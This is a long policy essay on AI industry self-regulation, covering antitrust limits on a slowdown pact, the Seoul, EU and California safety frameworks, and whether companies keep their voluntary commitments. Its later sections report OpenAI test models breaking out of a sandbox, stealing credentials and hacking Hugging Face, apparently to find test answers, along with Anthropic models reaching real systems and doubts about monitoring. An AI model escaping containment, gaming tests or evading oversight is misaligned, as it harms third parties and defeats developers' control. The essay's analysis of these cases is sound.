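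Agreeing on a test is legally much safer than agreeing on when to release models. If three developers adopt the same biological trial and each decides for itself what to do with the result, they still compete. If they also promise not to release a model that fails, they limit what customers can buy, but they can argue that the limit makes people more willing to trust and use AI. An agreement to improve their models more slowly is the hardest to defend, because developers compete by offering better models.

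Firms that agree to limit competition may violate antitrust law even if their aim is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court ruled that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and said some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

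On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs say the request for a waiver shows that the companies knew about the legal risk.

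The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public statements by several executives that a slowdown would be wise do not amount to a promise to each other, and the companies' joint work might have concerned only tests. But the lawsuit makes it riskier to discuss safety openly, and a careful lawyer would now tell a chief executive to say less.

US officials have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, the administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'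 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

Ferguson's suspicion has a sound economic basis. If a few companies agree to slow down, a newcomer can overtake them, and regulation that keeps newcomers out would protect their agreement. But a sincere safety pact has the same weakness, because it achieves little if another company releases the dangerous model instead. Companies would therefore ask for both a slowdown and limits on newcomers whether their motive was profit or safety. The terms of the slowdown would be better evidence of their motives, especially whether someone independent of the companies decides when it starts and ends, and whether the companies stay free to compete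 on price.

Some people want Congress to change antitrust law. Earlier in 2026, senators tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on security risks. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), by contrast, calls the companies' request "a ruse". The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

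Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also oppose an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the authorities. One said that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another pointed out that officials can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an outdated exemption. The Chamber chose the experts and quotes them anonymously, so their answers are better evidence of the range of arguments than of the balance of opinion.

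Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The Standards Authority would have a fair chance of a favourable letter for a scheme in which members share tests and safety findings but set their own release dates. Private plaintiffs could still sue, however, and a plan that let members delay each other's models would need much stronger protection. FINRA has that protection because Congress wrote its role into law. Direct government rules avoid most of the problem, since developers that delay a model because a statute requires it are not making a deal with each other.

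## The advantage of writing the rules first

A rule can favour whoever wrote it even if it costs every developer the same amount. Other companies have to adapt their tests and safeguards to it, and later legislators often start from an existing text. The writer may be a company, an industry or a country, and each hopes to gain something different.

A company moves first when others copy its practice. Suppose developer A runs the trial with 100 novices, finds that its model multiplies their success by 1.8, and then publishes the test with a danger threshold of 2. Developer B's model later scores 2.2. If a legislature turns A's test into law unchanged, B must add filters before release, but A doesn't have to. A hasn't cheated, since 2 is a reasonable round number, but it chose that threshold knowing which ones its own model would pass.

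An industry moves first when it adopts a standard before the legislature acts. All its members gain if the law is then milder or never passes. The Standards Authority would move first if it opened in early 2027, before Congress had passed a federal AI law.

A country that writes rules first gains an advantage when companies and governments elsewhere adopt them. Its own companies already comply, and its officials usually have the most influence over revisions.

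These interests can conflict. A company that wants its own practice to become law needs the legislature to act, which its industry may be hoping to prevent. Innes and Sam (2008) list both motives among the reasons a company might voluntarily cut its pollution. It may want to deter lobbying for tighter rules, or to encourage tighter rules that raise its rivals' costs.

### How much restraint prevents a law

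In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of an industry that wants to avoid regulation. The public has to spend time and money to get a law passed, much as a new company has to spend money to enter a market. An established company usually keeps newcomers out by making entry less profitable. In the model, the industry keeps the public from seeking a law by making people better off, voluntarily restraining itself just enough that a law is no longer worth fighting for.

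Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public but would cost 30 to enact, counting the campaign, the research and the legislators' time, for a net gain of 70. If developers volunteer restraint worth 70, the public does equally well without the law, and any small extra concession makes the voluntary arrangement better for the public. The developers still avoid nearly 30 worth of the restraint that the law would have required.

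If lobbying raises the cost of enactment to 60, the law would bring the public a net gain of only 40, so restraint worth 40 is enough to prevent it.

| Situation | Cost of enacting the law | Public's gain from the law | Restraint that forestalls it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap campaign | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Lobbying makes the campaign expensive | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cheap campaign, but companies keep half their promise | 30 | 70 | 70 promised | 35 |
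| Campaign costs more than the law is worth | 110 | −10 | None | 0 |

In the top row, the public loses nothing and the developers save money, so the arrangement is better overall than a law. The public can even gain, because companies don't know exactly what a campaign would cost, and a nervous industry that guessed 20 would offer restraint worth 80. The public would also gain if the law were badly written. A law that required tests for the wrong danger and was worth only 60 would bring 30 after the cost of enactment, far less than restraint worth 70.

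The public loses 30 when lobbying makes the campaign expensive, but that loss comes from the lobbying rather than the restraint. When companies keep only half of a promise worth 70, the public gets 35 and loses the other 35, because it gave up a law in the expectation that they would keep the whole promise. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* makes the same qualification, that the benefits of replacing law with private action depend on a genuine effort by the companies.

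The public can still campaign for a law after it discovers the shortfall, but by then a campaign may no longer be worthwhile. Suppose the law would bring its benefit of 100 evenly over ten years, after which new technology would make it obsolete. The law would then bring 10 a year and the half-kept promise 3.5. If the public finds out with six years left, a law still brings 60, or 30 after subtracting the campaign's cost of 30, which is more than the 21 from the promise. With four years left, the law brings 40, or 10 after the same cost. The promise would bring 14, so the public accepts a promise it knows is half broken. AI rules go out of date quickly, so early checks on voluntary promises are more valuable than in a slower industry.

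### Evidence for the model

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies released less as membership rose. This supports the model, but people who join such groups may also pressure companies as customers, employees or neighbours, so fear of regulation may not explain the whole effect.

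In an experiment reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

If AI works the same way, the Joint Commitment should weaken demand for a law more than the Standards Authority would, because the Commitment includes Meta and xAI. A reluctant company that joins an industry scheme helps its rivals politically, even if it changes little about its own models. But AI could be different, because a voluntary programme may reassure people less about an epidemic than about pollution.

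In the Joint Commitment, the government itself promoted the voluntary scheme. This resembles what economists call a public voluntary agreement, in which officials offer companies modest help and good publicity for reaching certain goals. Earlier work treated such agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) showed that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones.

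The White House accord fits Lyon's account better. Its host opposed federal AI legislation, so the administration was not going to impose the strict rule that the accord would replace. But Senate negotiators were working on a bill, so developers had some reason to offer restraint. Whether the public gained or lost depends on how likely that bill was to pass without the accord, which nobody can observe.

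### From company policy to the Seoul commitments

Frontier safety frameworks show what happens to an industry's early standard when governments do act. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with danger levels loosely based on those laboratories use for handling pathogens. Officials took an interest almost from the start, and the British government recommended this kind of policy to developers before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI published its own framework in December, with a scale from low to critical.

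At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025.

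Under the main promises, each company would define the threshold at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless safeguards reduced it, explain how it had chosen that threshold, and give examples. It would then monitor how close its models came to the threshold. If no safeguards could keep the risk below it, the company would commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

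The text also leaves much to discretion. Home governments would contribute to the thresholds only "as appropriate". A company would explain how, "if at all", it involved outsiders in assessing its risks. It could withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, and could change its approach later if it published its reasons.

Companies added their own details as they wrote their frameworks. Six days before the French summit, Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version of its framework, which also covered deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The Seoul text doesn't mention this danger.

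### From Seoul to Brussels and Sacramento

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53, both from 2025, have much in common with these earlier documents. The table compares the parts that matter most for a dangerous model.

| | Company policies, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | California SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of danger | Levels of dangerous capability | Thresholds for "intolerable" risk | Tiers of systemic risk, with a safety margin | Thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe |
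| Who sets it | The company | The company, with some government input | The company, but the EU's AI Office can challenge it | The company |
| If safeguards are inadequate | The company stops development or holds back the model | The company does not develop or deploy the model | The company goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable | The company follows its own framework |
| Outside evaluators | The company decides | The company explains their role, if any | The company must use them, with exceptions | The company discloses their role |
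| Who reads the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public |

Both governments copied the basic method, in which a company defines a dangerous level of capability, tests for it and describes its safeguards in a framework. The Seoul signatories promised to protect "unreleased model weights", and SB 53 repeats that phrase. California also kept an exception for trade secrets.

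The new documents also tightened other parts of the Seoul commitments. Those commitments let each company decide which severe risks to cover, while the Code requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight. The Seoul commitments defined frontier AI by comparing a model with the most advanced ones available. The Code and SB 53 instead use computing thresholds, which a company can check for itself.

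The Code's safety margin could change what a company decides after the trial with novices. The trial found a ratio of 1.8, with a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.5. A company with a threshold of 2 and no margin could release the model. The Code requires the company to allow for the uncertainty of its tests, so a result this imprecise and this close to the threshold should lead it to run a larger trial or strengthen its safeguards.

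California's SB 53 left out the hardest promise in the Seoul text, which is to hold back a model that the developer can't make safe. SB 53 requires this only if the developer's own framework promises it, and the developer can later remove the promise. California also dropped the idea that governments should help choose the thresholds.

Companies that once supplied vocabulary to lawmakers may now be borrowing terms from them. One developer's framework in a comparison from METR (2025) defines "systemic risk tiers", which is the Code's term.

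### Tested practice or early control

This history can be read more favorably, as companies giving lawmakers rules they had already tested. Wildeford makes this argument for using voluntary commitments as a trial period before law. By September 2025, Anthropic had worked under a framework for two years and revised it several times. California's legislators could see that developers could define thresholds, run tests and publish the results while staying in business. Companies have also kept developing the method. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a new level to its framework to catch less extreme risks earlier, although no law required it to.

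Wong argues in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that companies write informal rules quickly and with their own goals in mind. If governments later turn those rules into law, the goals go into the law too. Legislators who lack technical skills may come to depend on the industry, and the largest companies can afford the most research and lobbying. In Wong's view, lawmaking is slow partly because it takes time to hear from everyone else.

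The drafting history gives each side some support. Only companies signed the Seoul commitments, and two governments announced them. But campaign groups and academics also worked on the EU's Code, which independent experts drafted. Developers had separate workshops with those experts, an advantage most other participants lacked.

After vetoing California's SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and, in June, recommended greater transparency. SB 53 drew on their report. Elected legislators debated and passed the bill, so the industry did not write the law by itself.

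The public had a say, but mostly over a method that companies had already designed. Legislators were willing to go beyond existing practice with SB 1047, but its veto shows how hard that was.

Two years of company frameworks showed that the method was workable, but not that any company had chosen the right threshold, because almost any threshold looks adequate until a model causes a disaster. None of these documents specifies how much help for a novice is too much. The friendlier reading explains why lawmakers kept the method, but its only explanation for why they let companies choose the threshold is that nobody else was ready to do so in 2025. If legislators still leave that choice to the companies once public bodies have several years of test results, the critical reading will look much stronger.

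### American plans for the world

Countries are in a similar contest. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios. In Hassabis's plan, the American standards body would be a starting point for shared international standards, and its main leverage over foreign developers would be access to the American market. Before publishing the plan, Hassabis briefed the Trump administration, the heads of rival developers and European officials, Axios reports.

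OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, proposes common measurements, rules for reporting incidents, and a way to make national and international standards compatible. One of its headings is "The United States should lead". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, notes that the proposal also covers AI systems that improve themselves.

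Two days later, Altman and Amodei spoke at the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models, so governments outside the United States would not have to rely on a certificate alone.

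### Europe's market

The European Union has no developer at the very front of the field, but it has a large market. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model there, wherever the company is based. If a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU and the rules cost it $50 million, it will almost certainly comply.

Whether a developer follows European rules elsewhere depends on how much it costs to treat Europeans differently. Once a developer has assessed a model for biological risk, it can use the assessment in every country at almost no extra cost. But it can switch on a filter only for European users. European rules about how a company tests and documents a model should therefore spread more easily than rules about how it offers the model to customers.

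OpenAI has already tried to bring European rules to California. In August 2025, it urged Newsom to treat developers that had signed the EU's Code as complying with the state's requirements, which would have spared OpenAI a second set of rules.

Europe's power to set rules by controlling access to its market has limits, because companies can delay a product there or not release it, and customers may then blame the regulators. The United States has the same kind of power through its own market, so if the two sets of rules conflicted, developers would have to choose one or build two versions.

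### Governments try to move first

In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want evaluators to have enough access to assess risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

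They also want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross a capability threshold. This is much weaker than agreeing to create one. The United States and China did not join, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), and most frontier developers are in those two countries.

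On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The governments included France, Japan, Canada and Britain, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta, xAI and the US government did not sign.

The declaration shows how an early text can shape later ones. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork and calls for a common framework that builds on existing ones. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so what they already do becomes part of the standard. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A government could therefore write its own standard or accept one from an industry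 body.

The declaration is weaker than the Seoul commitments on one point. Developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, but they don't repeat the promise to hold back a model if they can't reduce its risks below a threshold.

Britain is trying to bring in the countries that stayed away. It will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described the prime minister's pitch for Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham committed to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

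1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Nearly every government could accept these aims because they contain no tests or thresholds, but those details could matter more. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain has a smaller market than the United States or the EU, but few other governments have comparable experience of testing frontier models. A well-drafted proposal could become the draft that everyone else works from.

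On the same day as Burnham's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered a competing starting point for shared safety standards.

### Why other countries would accept American standards

Many governments have practical reasons to rely on American tests. Few can afford to examine every frontier model themselves, but their citizens use the models anyway. If a US industry body has tested a model, accepting the result costs them nothing and is probably better than having no test.

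Dependence of this kind can also cause resentment. Wong warns that companies may export their own values to countries with few alternatives to their technology, and weaken rules those countries have developed for themselves. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards. They would reserve seats on it for allied governments and public interest groups from the start. This would help, but on a board of 22 like FINRA's, two allied members could do little more than object.

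Nguyen and colleagues also appeal to American self-interest. A certificate that foreign buyers trust would help US companies compete with cheaper models built to someone else's standards, but those buyers have little reason to trust a certificate that the industry issues to itself. After the export controls of June 2026, a foreign government might also reasonably fear that an American safety body would put American interests first.

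Aviation shows that countries can rely on American certificates for decades and then stop. Many regulators accept much of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) work on American aircraft. But in March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did. Europe's regulator then carried out its own review before letting the plane fly again.

Other countries could accept American measurements without accepting American thresholds. Suppose a US body runs the trial with novices and gets a ratio of 1.8. It approves the model because its threshold is 2, while a European regulator with a threshold of 1.5 demands stronger filters. Both use the same trial, so the developer pays for it only once. This works only if the body publishes the ratio and its margin of error, not just whether the model passed. The Paris signatories have agreed to publish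 their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. The Standards Authority could do the same from its first test.

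## Whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments

An early voluntary standard does the public little good if the companies that signed it ignore it. Outsiders struggle to check whether companies comply, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and labeling AI-generated content. The companies intended to keep them until laws covering the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they did.

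In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI ethics, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

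The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged 41.

Forum membership may not have caused this gap of about 34 points. All six members were also among the first seven signatories, and most are large companies with plenty of staff to write documentation. Membership directly earned points on one indicator, about sharing information on risks, but that indicator is worth only 3 percentage points.

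| What the companies promised | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100 per cent | Every company did this |
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92 per cent | Eight companies have no such models and mostly got the points automatically; the other eight averaged 84 |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34 per cent | Eight companies scored zero |
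| Share information with governments | 13 per cent | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point |
| Protect model weights | 17 per cent | Eleven companies scored zero |

Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising, but they did much worse on protecting model weights, which costs money and impresses few customers. Across that commitment's three indicators, the 16 companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the same figure, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent.) Some of the zeros went to companies that hardly develop their own models, so the commitment never suited them well.

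### Silence and breach

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance. The company may still have kept its promise. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything about their conduct.

One of the indicators for protecting weights was a programme to detect theft by insiders. Only one of the 16 companies, Anthropic, had published evidence of such a programme, so the score for that indicator is 6 per cent. Some, all or none of the other 15 may have one that they keep secret for security reasons.

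The scores can also be too generous, because a document describing a security practice doesn't prove that employees follow it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The 30 indicators also count equally, so a company gets as much credit for supporting AI education as for protecting its models from theft.

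Companies can reasonably keep some of this information secret, but not all of it. At least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report publicly on what they have done to meet a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

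### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit in France is easier to check. METR's 2025 comparison of such frameworks covered 12 companies, including 10 of the 16 original signatories and two that had joined later. It did not include Mistral AI or Zhipu.ai, which had both signed in Seoul.

Some companies kept the promise only in part. Just before the summit, xAI published a draft that applied only to future models. The company said a revised version would follow within three months, but the revised version appeared in August 2025, about three months late.

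In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks afterwards. Sixty British legislators later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. Both sides can cite the Seoul text, which commits companies to being open about their models and the role of outside testers but sets no deadline for disclosure after a release. Google received some bad publicity but no other penalty.

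People outside the companies can say little about whether the most demanding promise is kept, which is to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot keep below its own threshold, because a company that held one back might never mention it. Anthropic has at least delayed a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Amodei listed the delay of Mythos and very strict filters on biological questions among the steps that had cost the company money. That cost makes them stronger evidence than a signed commitment, though Amodei chose the examples.

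### Grades for safety practices

Other researchers have judged companies against outside standards of good practice instead of their own promises. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published grades for eight developers. It collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and a panel of independent experts graded each company. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, scored in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people.

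OpenAI's C+ from the institute is compatible with its 83 per cent from Wang and colleagues, because a company can keep a weak promise perfectly and still deserve a poor grade for safety. The institute's grades depend more than Wang and colleagues' scores on experts' views of what safety requires, and the institute has a cause to promote. The grades also predate the most serious incident so far, the breach at Hugging Face in July 2026.

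### What METR saw at Anthropic

Public documents show only part of what a company does, so the evaluator METR's reviews of Anthropic are especially useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of mid-July. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low. In February, it had called this risk very low. It argued, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

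Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

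The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

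How long a risk stays low depends partly on why it is low. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model wants to do something catastrophic, a 1 per cent chance that it is able to, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.05 per cent. If the next model has the same safeguards but a 50 per cent chance of being able to, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5 per cent.

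METR had been similarly critical before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

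METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold in July. A company that sets its own threshold usually also judges whether a model has crossed it, and here a well-informed outsider thought the company's judgment might be wrong.

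METR had much wider access for this November work, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

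Anthropic has since given METR a more permanent role. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with office space and company hardware, and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse the job. Gyges is right about authority, since METR cannot make Anthropic fix anything. The charge of dependence is weaker, because METR published a harsh verdict on the misalignment report when Anthropic could still have blocked it.

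Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to prove or disprove, and that a model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because its training taught it to pass that test. More independence would not solve this problem, and even an auditor with complete access would have to rely on judgement.

### The breach at Hugging Face

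In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no outside connection. The models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then got into other parts of OpenAI's network, stole login credentials and broke into Hugging Face's servers (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face*). Hugging Face concluded that the models were looking for the answers to their test.

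OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and published a longer report on 26 August. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had bypassed its controls and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. It said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the models had accessed five customer datasets. The two statements may refer to different companies' customers.

A public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). This goes further than earlier press reports that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security. The group wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking anyone again.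 OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored warning signs and monitored its experiments poorly. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. The court has yet to test these allegations.

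OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. An OpenAI spokesperson cited the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI has also moved its tests to more isolated environments and restricted their internet access.

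Anthropic's experience supports part of this defence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had to break through a barrier to get out.

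Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It found the fourth in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review had led Anthropic to an incident that its first search missed, before METR had given any opinion. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. But Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from that description. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled this better.

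### Which promises covered the breach

None of the eight White House commitments specifically dealt with keeping a model contained during a test. Their section on safety was about making products safe before public release, and these models were still experimental. OpenAI had promised to test its models' cyber abilities, and it was doing so when the models escaped. A scorer using the 30 indicators could have given OpenAI full marks for this kind of testing in the week of the breach.

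The Seoul commitments came closer, because signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, not only before release. But each company chose its own thresholds and safeguards, so a critic would have to show that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 does cover models that hack other systems, but the companies signed it two months after the breach.

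OpenAI had also made a legally binding promise. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed an agreement with it that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement did not prevent the breach, but it may have helped afterwards by giving the attorney general an existing relationship with the company and a written record of its commitments.

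The voluntary promises carried no penalty of their own, but they may still expose OpenAI to legal liability. Bonta argues that the company's public assurances about safety and security were deceptive, and California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits fraudulent business practices. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on this ground, so the law gives voluntary commitments some force, but it may also lead companies to promise less.

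The possible penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta is suing two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the maximum is $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each customer OpenAI misled counts as one, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices.

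### How well companies obey binding rules

It would be unfair to compare these promises with a law that everyone obeys, since the AI laws themselves have a short and imperfect record. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months.

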